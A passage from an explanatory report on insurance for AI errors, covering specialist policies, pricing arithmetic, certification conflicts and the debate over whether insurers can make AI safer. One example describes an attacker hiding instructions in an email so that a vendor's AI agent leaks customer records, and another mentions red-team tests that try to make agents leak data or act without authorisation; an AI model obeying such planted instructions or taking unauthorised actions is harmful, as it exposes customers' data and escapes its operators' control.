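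CSIS describes Testudo's policy as claims-made cover for medium and large businesses that use generative AI. Atrium, one of the policy's backers, says it covers legal costs and damages when third parties sue over AI-generated outputs. Insurance Insider's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd’s* classes it as a form of general liability cover, with an initial limit of $8.5 million that new backers have since raised to $9.25 million. A professional firm would need to check that the policy pays for purely financial losses caused by bad advice.

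The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers the highest limits of these specialists, up to $50 million per customer according to CSIS. It requires a certificate showing that the AI agent has passed AIUC's own tests. The voice AI company ElevenLabs announced that it was the first to have such a policy.

### How Vanguard AI divides a loss

A separate AI policy gives insurers another boundary to argue about. Chaucer and Armilla tried to settle the argument in advance with Vanguard AI, a package that combines Chaucer's cyber and technology E&O cover with Armilla's AI policy. Armilla (2026) describes the division as follows:

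| What happened | Which cover responds |
|---|---|
| A breach, ransomware attack or system outage | Chaucer's cyber cover |
| A failed technology service or a professional services claim | Chaucer's technology E&O cover |
| A wrong output, underperformance or an agent's action, with no cyber event | Armilla's AI policy |
| A mixture of these | Each covers its own kind of harm, under rules agreed in advance |

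The AI policy has its own limit of $25 million or more, separate from the $10 million limit for cyber, so AI claims don't use up the money available for a hack.

Suppose an attacker hides instructions in an email that a vendor's AI agent reads. The agent then sends out private customer records and miscalculates customers' invoices. Dealing with the leak costs $300,000, and the wrong invoices cost customers $200,000. Without agreed rules for dividing the losses, the AI insurer could refuse to pay anything because a cyberattack caused them, while the cyber insurer could refuse to pay for the invoices. If the rules divided losses by type of harm, the cyber policy would probably pay the $300,000 and the AI policy the $200,000, less any retentions.

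This works less well when there is only one kind of harm. If a vendor's contract-review tool misses a clause, that is both a failed technology service and a wrong AI output, and the launch announcement doesn't explain how the rules would treat it. But Chaucer also backs Armilla's policy, so it has less to gain from pushing a claim from one policy to the other.

### Guaranteeing performance

Some insurers cover the accuracy guarantees that E&O policies often exclude. The reinsurer Munich Re has done so since 2018 and calls its product aiSure. If measured accuracy falls below the agreed level, the vendor owes its customer compensation and the insurer covers it. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the cover requires "no legal liability element", so nobody has to prove negligence.

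The insurer Mosaic now sells a version that covers up to 15 million euros or dollars. It supplements technology E&O, which still covers outages and negligent deployment, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*. In the Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, gives examples of possible guarantees: that a quality-control system detects 95% of defects, or that a fraud detector identifies at least 98% of fraudulent transactions.

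Suppose a vendor guarantees that its tool will classify documents with 95% accuracy. Over a year, the tool processes 10,000 documents and classifies 92% of them correctly. It makes 800 errors, 300 more than the guarantee allows. At the contract's rate of $400 per extra error, the vendor owes its customer $120,000. The vendor pays a $20,000 retention and the insurer pays the remaining $100,000.

The first 500 errors also cost the customer $400 each, or $200,000 in total, which nobody reimburses. Nor does the payment depend on what each error actually cost. If one of the 300 reimbursed errors loses the customer $900,000, the guarantee pays $400 for it, and if the tool had scored 96%, the guarantee would have paid nothing. Insurers call this mismatch between payout and loss basis risk. E&O insurance is slower and requires a legal claim, but its payout is based on the actual loss. That makes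 it better for a rare, expensive error than a performance guarantee, which suits many small, similar errors.

Someone also has to measure the accuracy, which requires knowing the right answers. If the customer checked a random sample of 100 documents, a tool with a true accuracy of 95% would score 92% or worse about one time in eight by chance. With a sample of 10,000, chance could not plausibly explain a score that low.

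A good test result can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) distinguish two causes. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a tool tested on leases is later used on loan agreements. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes, for example because a court has reinterpreted a standard clause.

### Setting the price

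An insurer can work out a basic premium like this:

premium = (expected claims + charge for uncertainty) ÷ (1 − expense and profit share)

Expected claims are the chance of a claim multiplied by the average payout. The charge for uncertainty is extra money in case that estimate is too low or many customers claim at once. The expense and profit share is the fraction of the premium that goes to commission, staff, testing and profit. The formula divides by one minus this share because the rest of the premium has to cover expected claims and the charge for uncertainty.

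Suppose the insurer of the document tool estimates a 10% chance each year of a $100,000 payout, so it expects to pay $10,000 a year in claims. It adds $5,000 for uncertainty and needs 40% of the premium for expenses and profit, so it charges $15,000 ÷ 0.6, or $25,000. If better test data allowed the insurer to cut the uncertainty charge to $2,000, the premium would fall to $20,000, even though the tool was no more accurate.

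Munich Re first examines how the vendor built the model and what could go wrong, such as unrepresentative training data. It then uses past performance to estimate how likely the model is to fall short, and sets the premium according to how good and stable that performance has been. This is a sound way to price a guarantee because Munich Re measures the same performance that determines whether it has to pay.

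Liability is harder to price because most errors never become claims. Suppose lawyers use a tool that makes 800 errors a year, and they catch 95% of them. If one in 40 of the remaining errors leads to a claim, the insurer should expect one claim a year. If the lawyers catch only 90%, it should expect two. Raising the tool's accuracy from 92% to 94% would cut claims by a quarter, but that decline in human review would double them. Ramakrishnan may well be able to estimate a model's failure rate, but a liability insurer also needs to know who checks the output and how well.

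Zhu would price AI agents largely on whether they have authority to move money, contact outsiders, change live software or make decisions about people. The same model is a small risk when it drafts research notes subject to several layers of approval and a large one when it approves loans. Zhu's sample policy clauses require documented human approval, or an equivalent control, for important actions. They also require the customer to keep logs and to tell the insurer when an agent gains new powers. Zhu cautions against cancelling cover over trivial breaches.

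Testudo works much faster. Its chief executive told Ross (2026) that it can quote a price within an hour from high-level facts about the customer's business, its AI application and the provider of the underlying model. It also scans US lawsuits to see where claims come from. An hour leaves little time to test how a particular customer uses AI. Harbor, a startup that raised $10 million in October, plans instead to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

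AIUC bases its underwriting on a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six areas, with an annual audit and quarterly technical tests. Testers try to make agents hallucinate, leak data or take unauthorised actions. AIUC says its prices reflect how safe a system is (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, but the company's announcement omits how many they failed and what the insurance cost.

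Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out that the vendor chooses which agent to certify and which auditor to hire. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused claims. That incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears, and other insurers provide at least some of the cover.

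Even an honestly issued certificate may not help much with pricing. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* argues that scores from AI governance platforms show whether a system meets a regulatory standard, not how likely a liability loss is or how much it would cost. AIUC's technical tests come closer to measuring the likelihood of a loss, but only claims data can show whether certification justifies a discount.

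### Objections and replies

CSIS complains that affirmative products cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, while AI litigation runs into billions. That is a serious problem for the largest AI developers. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in the filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, and that the company's insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Most professional firms have much smaller exposures. Even Armilla's limit of $5 million per model would cover the law firm's $1,050,000 loss, if the policy's other terms were met.

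Eligibility is a bigger obstacle for ordinary firms. Mosaic needs historical data that compares a model's predictions with what happened, which a new product won't have. CSIS argues that businesses using someone else's model are the most likely to need cover and the hardest to underwrite, because they can't inspect the model. AXA XL's endorsement leaves them out, but several newer products include them. Armilla offers cover for AI that a business bought, Testudo's product is for businesses that deploy generative AI, and Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* includes purchased systems. Zhu also lists a policy from the insurer HSB for small businesses that use AI, but it covers injury, property damage and advertising harm, not bad professional advice.

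It is much harder to answer the objection that nobody outside these companies can see whether the policies pay. Bertram told The Royal Gazette that performance cover has claims experience behind it, but gave no figures. Armilla's scenarios are illustrations, and its customer story is about a company, MKIII, buying a warranty on its loan model's accuracy, not making a claim. The launch announcements from AXA XL, CFC, Chaucer and Armilla don't mention any paid claims or give premiums. Vouch tells AI companies to budget more for insurance than software companies with the same headcount, mainly because of novel claims, third-party training data and regulators' attention. But Vouch sells insurance to startups, and its advice isn't evidence of what AI cover costs.

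The lack of published claims is weak evidence against policies launched since 2025, because liability claims often take years to resolve and insurers rarely publicise them. It is stronger evidence against performance guarantees, which Munich Re has sold since 2018 and which should pay quickly once someone has measured the AI's accuracy. Zhu notes that full policy wordings are also hard to find, so buyers often can't compare what triggers cover before asking for a quote.

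## Can insurance pricing make AI safer?

Insurers lose money when they pay for AI mistakes, so they have a reason to prevent them. But insured customers have less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Legal scholars have long argued over which effect is stronger. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout calls any reduction in harm that remains after moral hazard the "net regulatory effect" of insurance. Trout works for AIUC, which sells insurance for AI agents, so he has an interest in the answer. He says he finished the research before he joined and AIUC did not fund it.

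### The case for insurers as regulators

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers often know more about risk than regulators do, and lose customers if they set wasteful rules. The Cato Institute published a condensed version of their well-known argument. A regulator has to decide whether to require a safety measure, while an insurer can offer a discount for it and let each customer decide whether the discount is worth the cost. Insurers can also inspect and coach customers, insist on a safety code, pay for research or refuse cover.

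One of their examples is LoJack, a transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. It also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars. The owner who buys it gets nothing for that, but an insurer that covers many of those cars benefits, and insurers often gave LoJack owners a 20% discount.

Professional liability insurers have similar tools. Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, list seven, including risk-based pricing, contract design, claims management and research, and examine how insurers use them with lawyers and doctors. The most encouraging medical precedent is the Closed Claims Project, which pooled malpractice claims against anaesthetists. Trout and colleagues credit the project with using those claims to improve practice, which helped to reduce deaths sharply. It worked by showing doctors what had gone wrong rather than by offering them a discount.

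Trout and colleagues want something similar for AI, as part of an "insurance stack" with eight parts: incident data, models of accumulation, safety standards, contract wording, risk evaluation, pricing, monitoring and claims handling. If an AI tool misses a clause, for example, the claims adjuster would record why the tool failed and whether a lawyer checked its work. That record would go into a shared database, which would help standard-setters decide what checks to recommend and underwriters decide what to charge. Many of the parts are of little use without the others, and no single insurer wants to pay for a database that helps its competitors. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer AI cover in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry builds the parts together.

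### When a safeguard pays

Suppose an AI vendor can expect $200,000 a year in losses from customers' claims. A $40,000 safeguard, such as a second model that checks the first one's output, would cut those losses to $120,000. If the vendor is fully insured and its premium falls by the full $80,000, it saves a net $40,000, so it buys the safeguard.

Now suppose the insurer bases the premium on the vendor's revenue, and the vendor bears 10% of its losses. The safeguard saves the vendor only $8,000 in losses and doesn't change the premium, so the vendor doesn't buy it. The insurer would have saved the other $72,000. It could have made the purchase worthwhile for the vendor by offering a discount of more than $32,000, but only if it knew that the safeguard worked and that the vendor was using it.

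A vendor with no insurance would have bought the safeguard anyway, because it would have saved the full $80,000. The revenue-based policy made the vendor less careful, and the perfectly priced policy only restored its original level of care. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, law professors whom Trout cites among the sceptics, raised this objection in 2022, arguing that much of what looks like regulation by insurers is an effort to limit the carelessness that insurance causes.

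Trout accepts this logic and concludes that insurance can reduce harm only where incentives would be bad without it, as when a company can't pay for the damage it might do. Suppose the vendor's $200,000 reflects a 2% chance of a $10 million claim, the safeguard cuts the chance to 1.2%, and the vendor has only $1 million in assets. Without insurance, the vendor can't lose more than $1 million, so the safeguard saves it just $8,000 a year. With an accurately priced policy for the full $10 million, the safeguard would cut its premium by $80,000 a year. But unless a customer or the law requires such a policy, this vendor has little reason to buy one, since it would be paying to cover losses it could otherwise escape through bankruptcy.

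Insurers also can't charge for harm that nobody has to pay for. The Institute for Law & AI's (2025) comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* warn that insurance probably won't work without liability. Contracts between vendors and professionals show the problem on a small scale. The vendor in the law firm example owed at most $60,000 of a $1,050,000 loss, so its insurer would give only a small discount for a safer tool. The law firm's insurer has much more at stake, and so more reason to ask which tool the firm uses and who checks it.

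### The record of cyber insurance

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) base their pessimism on cyber insurance. US companies had to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, and they kept quiet about the others to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Most early cyber policies therefore covered only data breaches.

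Insurers judged customers' security by long questionnaires, which often missed technical details such as how a company had set up multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Insurers could learn little about risk from the answers, so they set most premiums by revenue or industry. As a result, customers, like the vendor that would save only $8,000, had little incentive to reduce their risk. In 2019 and 2020, ransomware claims rose far beyond what insurers had expected, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

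Trout reads the history differently. The NotPetya attack of 2017 caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet cyber insurers' claims that year came to only 32.4% of premiums. He attributes the later surge in this ratio to the pandemic, when companies moved to remote work before they could secure it, and notes that the ratio has since fallen.

Both points are weaker than they look. Merck's $1.4 billion NotPetya claim was against its property insurers, so it would not have appeared in the cyber figures. And Schwarcz and Wolff date the ransomware surge from 2019, before the pandemic. Even if Trout is right, insurers can profit without making anyone safer, by raising premiums and excluding the worst losses. Trout acknowledges that cyber insurers relied on extensive exclusions and sublimits. The ratios suggest that insurers priced the market as a whole fairly well, but he concedes that they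 are weak evidence of how well insurers priced individual customers, which is what would reward a customer for adopting a safeguard.

### Can insurers verify safety?

Monitoring can change behaviour when the insurer can observe the actions that affect risk. Trout cites a US study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. They were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once monitored.

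Replying to Schwarcz and Wolff in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) argues that AI is easier to examine than many new technologies because testers can attack a live system cheaply. He adds that cyber insurers no longer rely only on annual questionnaires but now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud providers. Trout and colleagues propose that AI insurers work with model providers to track how customers use AI.

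Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that most insurers have the experts to make AI safer through pricing. Underwriters may also be too trusting. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so comparing them is only weak evidence that underwriters are too trusting.

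Scanning is less useful for E&O than for cyber. It can detect a missing security update, but it can't show whether a lawyer read the contract before approving an AI tool's summary. An E&O insurer would need records of who checked what, and those might show only that somebody clicked "approve".

Insurers could learn more from the claims they pay, but lawyers can make this harder. Schwarcz and Wolff report that lawyers supplied by cyber insurers sometimes didn't want investigators to record which safeguards were in place, in case an opponent used the information in court, and Trout agrees that this happens. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. This would help, but a firm that is still being sued has good reason to resist.

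### Conditions in place of prices

Insurers can require a safeguard even if they can't price it. The vendor that wouldn't spend $40,000 to save $8,000 might well spend it to keep a policy that its customers demand. Trout's best evidence is that cyber insurers now agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, software that monitors individual computers for signs of attack.

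Schwarcz and Wolff reply that insurers often lack good evidence about which controls work best, and that experts agree even less about AI safeguards. The successful cyber insurance conditions also concern software that a company either has or doesn't have. A rule that a lawyer must check every AI-drafted contract is sensible but much harder to enforce.

Insurers may also require measures that reduce lawsuits without reducing harm. Trout cites research by Shauhin Talesh on employment practices insurance, which found that insurers mostly coached employers to avoid being sued. An AI insurer could similarly ask for disclaimers and written policies that look good in court but leave the error rate unchanged.

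Trout argues that even crude pricing has some value, because a premium based on revenue or scale rises as a company deploys more AI. That could discourage reckless expansion, though it doesn't reward care. The effect is probably slight for an ordinary vendor, whose premium is a small part of its costs.

### Does competition weaken standards?

Ben-Shahar and Logue expect competition to favour insurers that find cheap ways to prevent losses. Schwarcz and Wolff find that competition often had the opposite effect in cyber insurance. Brokers and customers wanted quick, easy assessments, and many insurers kept using questionnaires to avoid losing business.

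Another problem, which Abraham and Schwarcz point out, is that an insurer can pay to make a customer safer and then lose that customer to a competitor. Suppose an insurer pays $150,000 once for a safeguard that saves it $72,000 a year. It recovers its money in the third year. If the customer leaves after the first year, the insurer has lost $78,000, and the competitor gains a safer customer without having paid for the safeguard.

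Avraham and Porat argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023) that insurers can gain from danger because it leads people to buy more insurance. For instance, when insurers pay ransoms, they fund new attacks, which increase demand for cyber cover. Trout notes that other scholars dispute the claim that insurers do this deliberately.

He would prefer fewer, more specialised insurers, ideally mutuals, which belong to their policyholders. He finds that nearly all the prominent successes of regulation by insurance involve mutuals, and the studies he cites include work on mutual insurance among large US law firms. Mutual insurance is a promising model for AI-assisted legal work because firms that share their losses have a reason to care how well the others check their AI tools.

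However, a dominant insurer has an incentive to keep professional standards low. Courts usually judge negligence by comparing a professional's conduct with normal practice, so an insurer that covers a whole profession could limit claims by keeping normal practice undemanding. Trout acknowledges this risk.

### Catastrophic harm

The largest AI developers need far more cover than they can buy. CSIS reports that OpenAI has only about $300 million. Insurers told Trout that they might cover AI catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, compared with $0.9 million to $9 million for ordinary technology E&O cover, at 0.3% to 3%. Trout expects that nobody would sell catastrophe cover much above $500 million.

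A large company can instead insure itself through a captive, an insurer that it owns. Google and Microsoft already have captives. But a captive is unlikely to deny coverage to its parent or make it slow down, so Trout thinks using captives would eliminate nearly all of insurance's potential to improve safety.

His model is nuclear power. In the 1950s, US utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, which insurers weren't offering. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance, specified who was liable and promised government money for losses above the insured amount. Insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges based on what it finds.

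The pool also seems to have priced the risk well. A 1981 study calculated from its premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

Premiums include a charge for uncertainty, so the insurers' figure may partly reflect caution rather than better knowledge. Federal regulators inspected the same plants, which makes it hard to say how much of the industry's safety record is due to insurance. Adjusted for inflation, the pool's maximum cover has barely grown since 1957.

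Insurers do much worse with dangers they haven't thought of. Before September 11, 2001, they usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost. After paying $32.5 billion for losses from the attacks, they excluded it or raised prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

### Mandates, data and backstops

Trout expects insurance to do little about small risks, or about product accidents, in which a company harms its own customers. Customers can leave and warn others, so the company already has a reason to take care. Most E&O claims involve this kind of harm, as when clients sue their lawyers or businesses sue their software suppliers. Studies of pollution insurance fit his view. Insurance against small, frequent releases sometimes increased pollution or reduced it only a little, while insurance against large spills and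 leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm.

E&O has some exceptions. The applicants in *Mobley* never chose Workday's software, so they couldn't punish Workday by taking their business elsewhere. And a law firm's client rarely knows whether anyone checked the AI tool's work. Trout's review of the economic research finds that companies take less care when customers can't see how safe a product is. He thinks insurers can help by backing a warranty or certificate with their own money. For ordinary AI tools, such backing may improve safety more than adjusting E&O premiums.

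Trout wants the law to require insurance for catastrophes, but he warns that a badly designed mandate would achieve little. If many vendors and deployers had to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, he expects insurers would compete for the business, examine customers lightly and exclude catastrophes where they could. He would instead require only a few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, and captive insurers wouldn't count. Since nobody sells such policies, he would encourage the developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers didn't.

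AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds as another source of money. Investors would put up the money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but could lose it if a defined AI catastrophe occurred.

Trout would also make developers liable for catastrophes whether or not they were negligent, so that their insurers couldn't save money through clever legal defences. In an abstract reproduced by LexBlog, Mark Geistfeld warns that broad strict liability could raise insurance costs by more than its safety benefit is worth. Many injured people already have health insurance, so customers would pay higher prices for duplicate cover. That objection applies mainly to physical injuries, which many E&O policies exclude.

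CSIS's proposals would do more for ordinary E&O insurers, which need better information more than they need $2 billion policies. CSIS wants the US standards agency NIST to run an AI incident database modelled on aviation's reporting system, and governments to license independent organisations that verify AI systems. Trout and colleagues also want a database at NIST, along with mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff favour mandatory reporting too, and think the United States lost twenty years by leaving insurers to collect cyber data on their own. Incident reports would be useful to regulators and AI developers even if insurers never managed to price safety.

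CSIS also wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop, modelled on Price-Anderson, for correlated AI losses too large for private insurers. This would keep cover available, but it could make insurers and developers less careful. Trout cites evidence that the federal terrorism insurance programme, which doesn't charge according to risk, had this effect on insurers. He suggests the government could charge AI developers risk-based premiums for its share, perhaps set using prediction markets, but says the method still needs considerable work.
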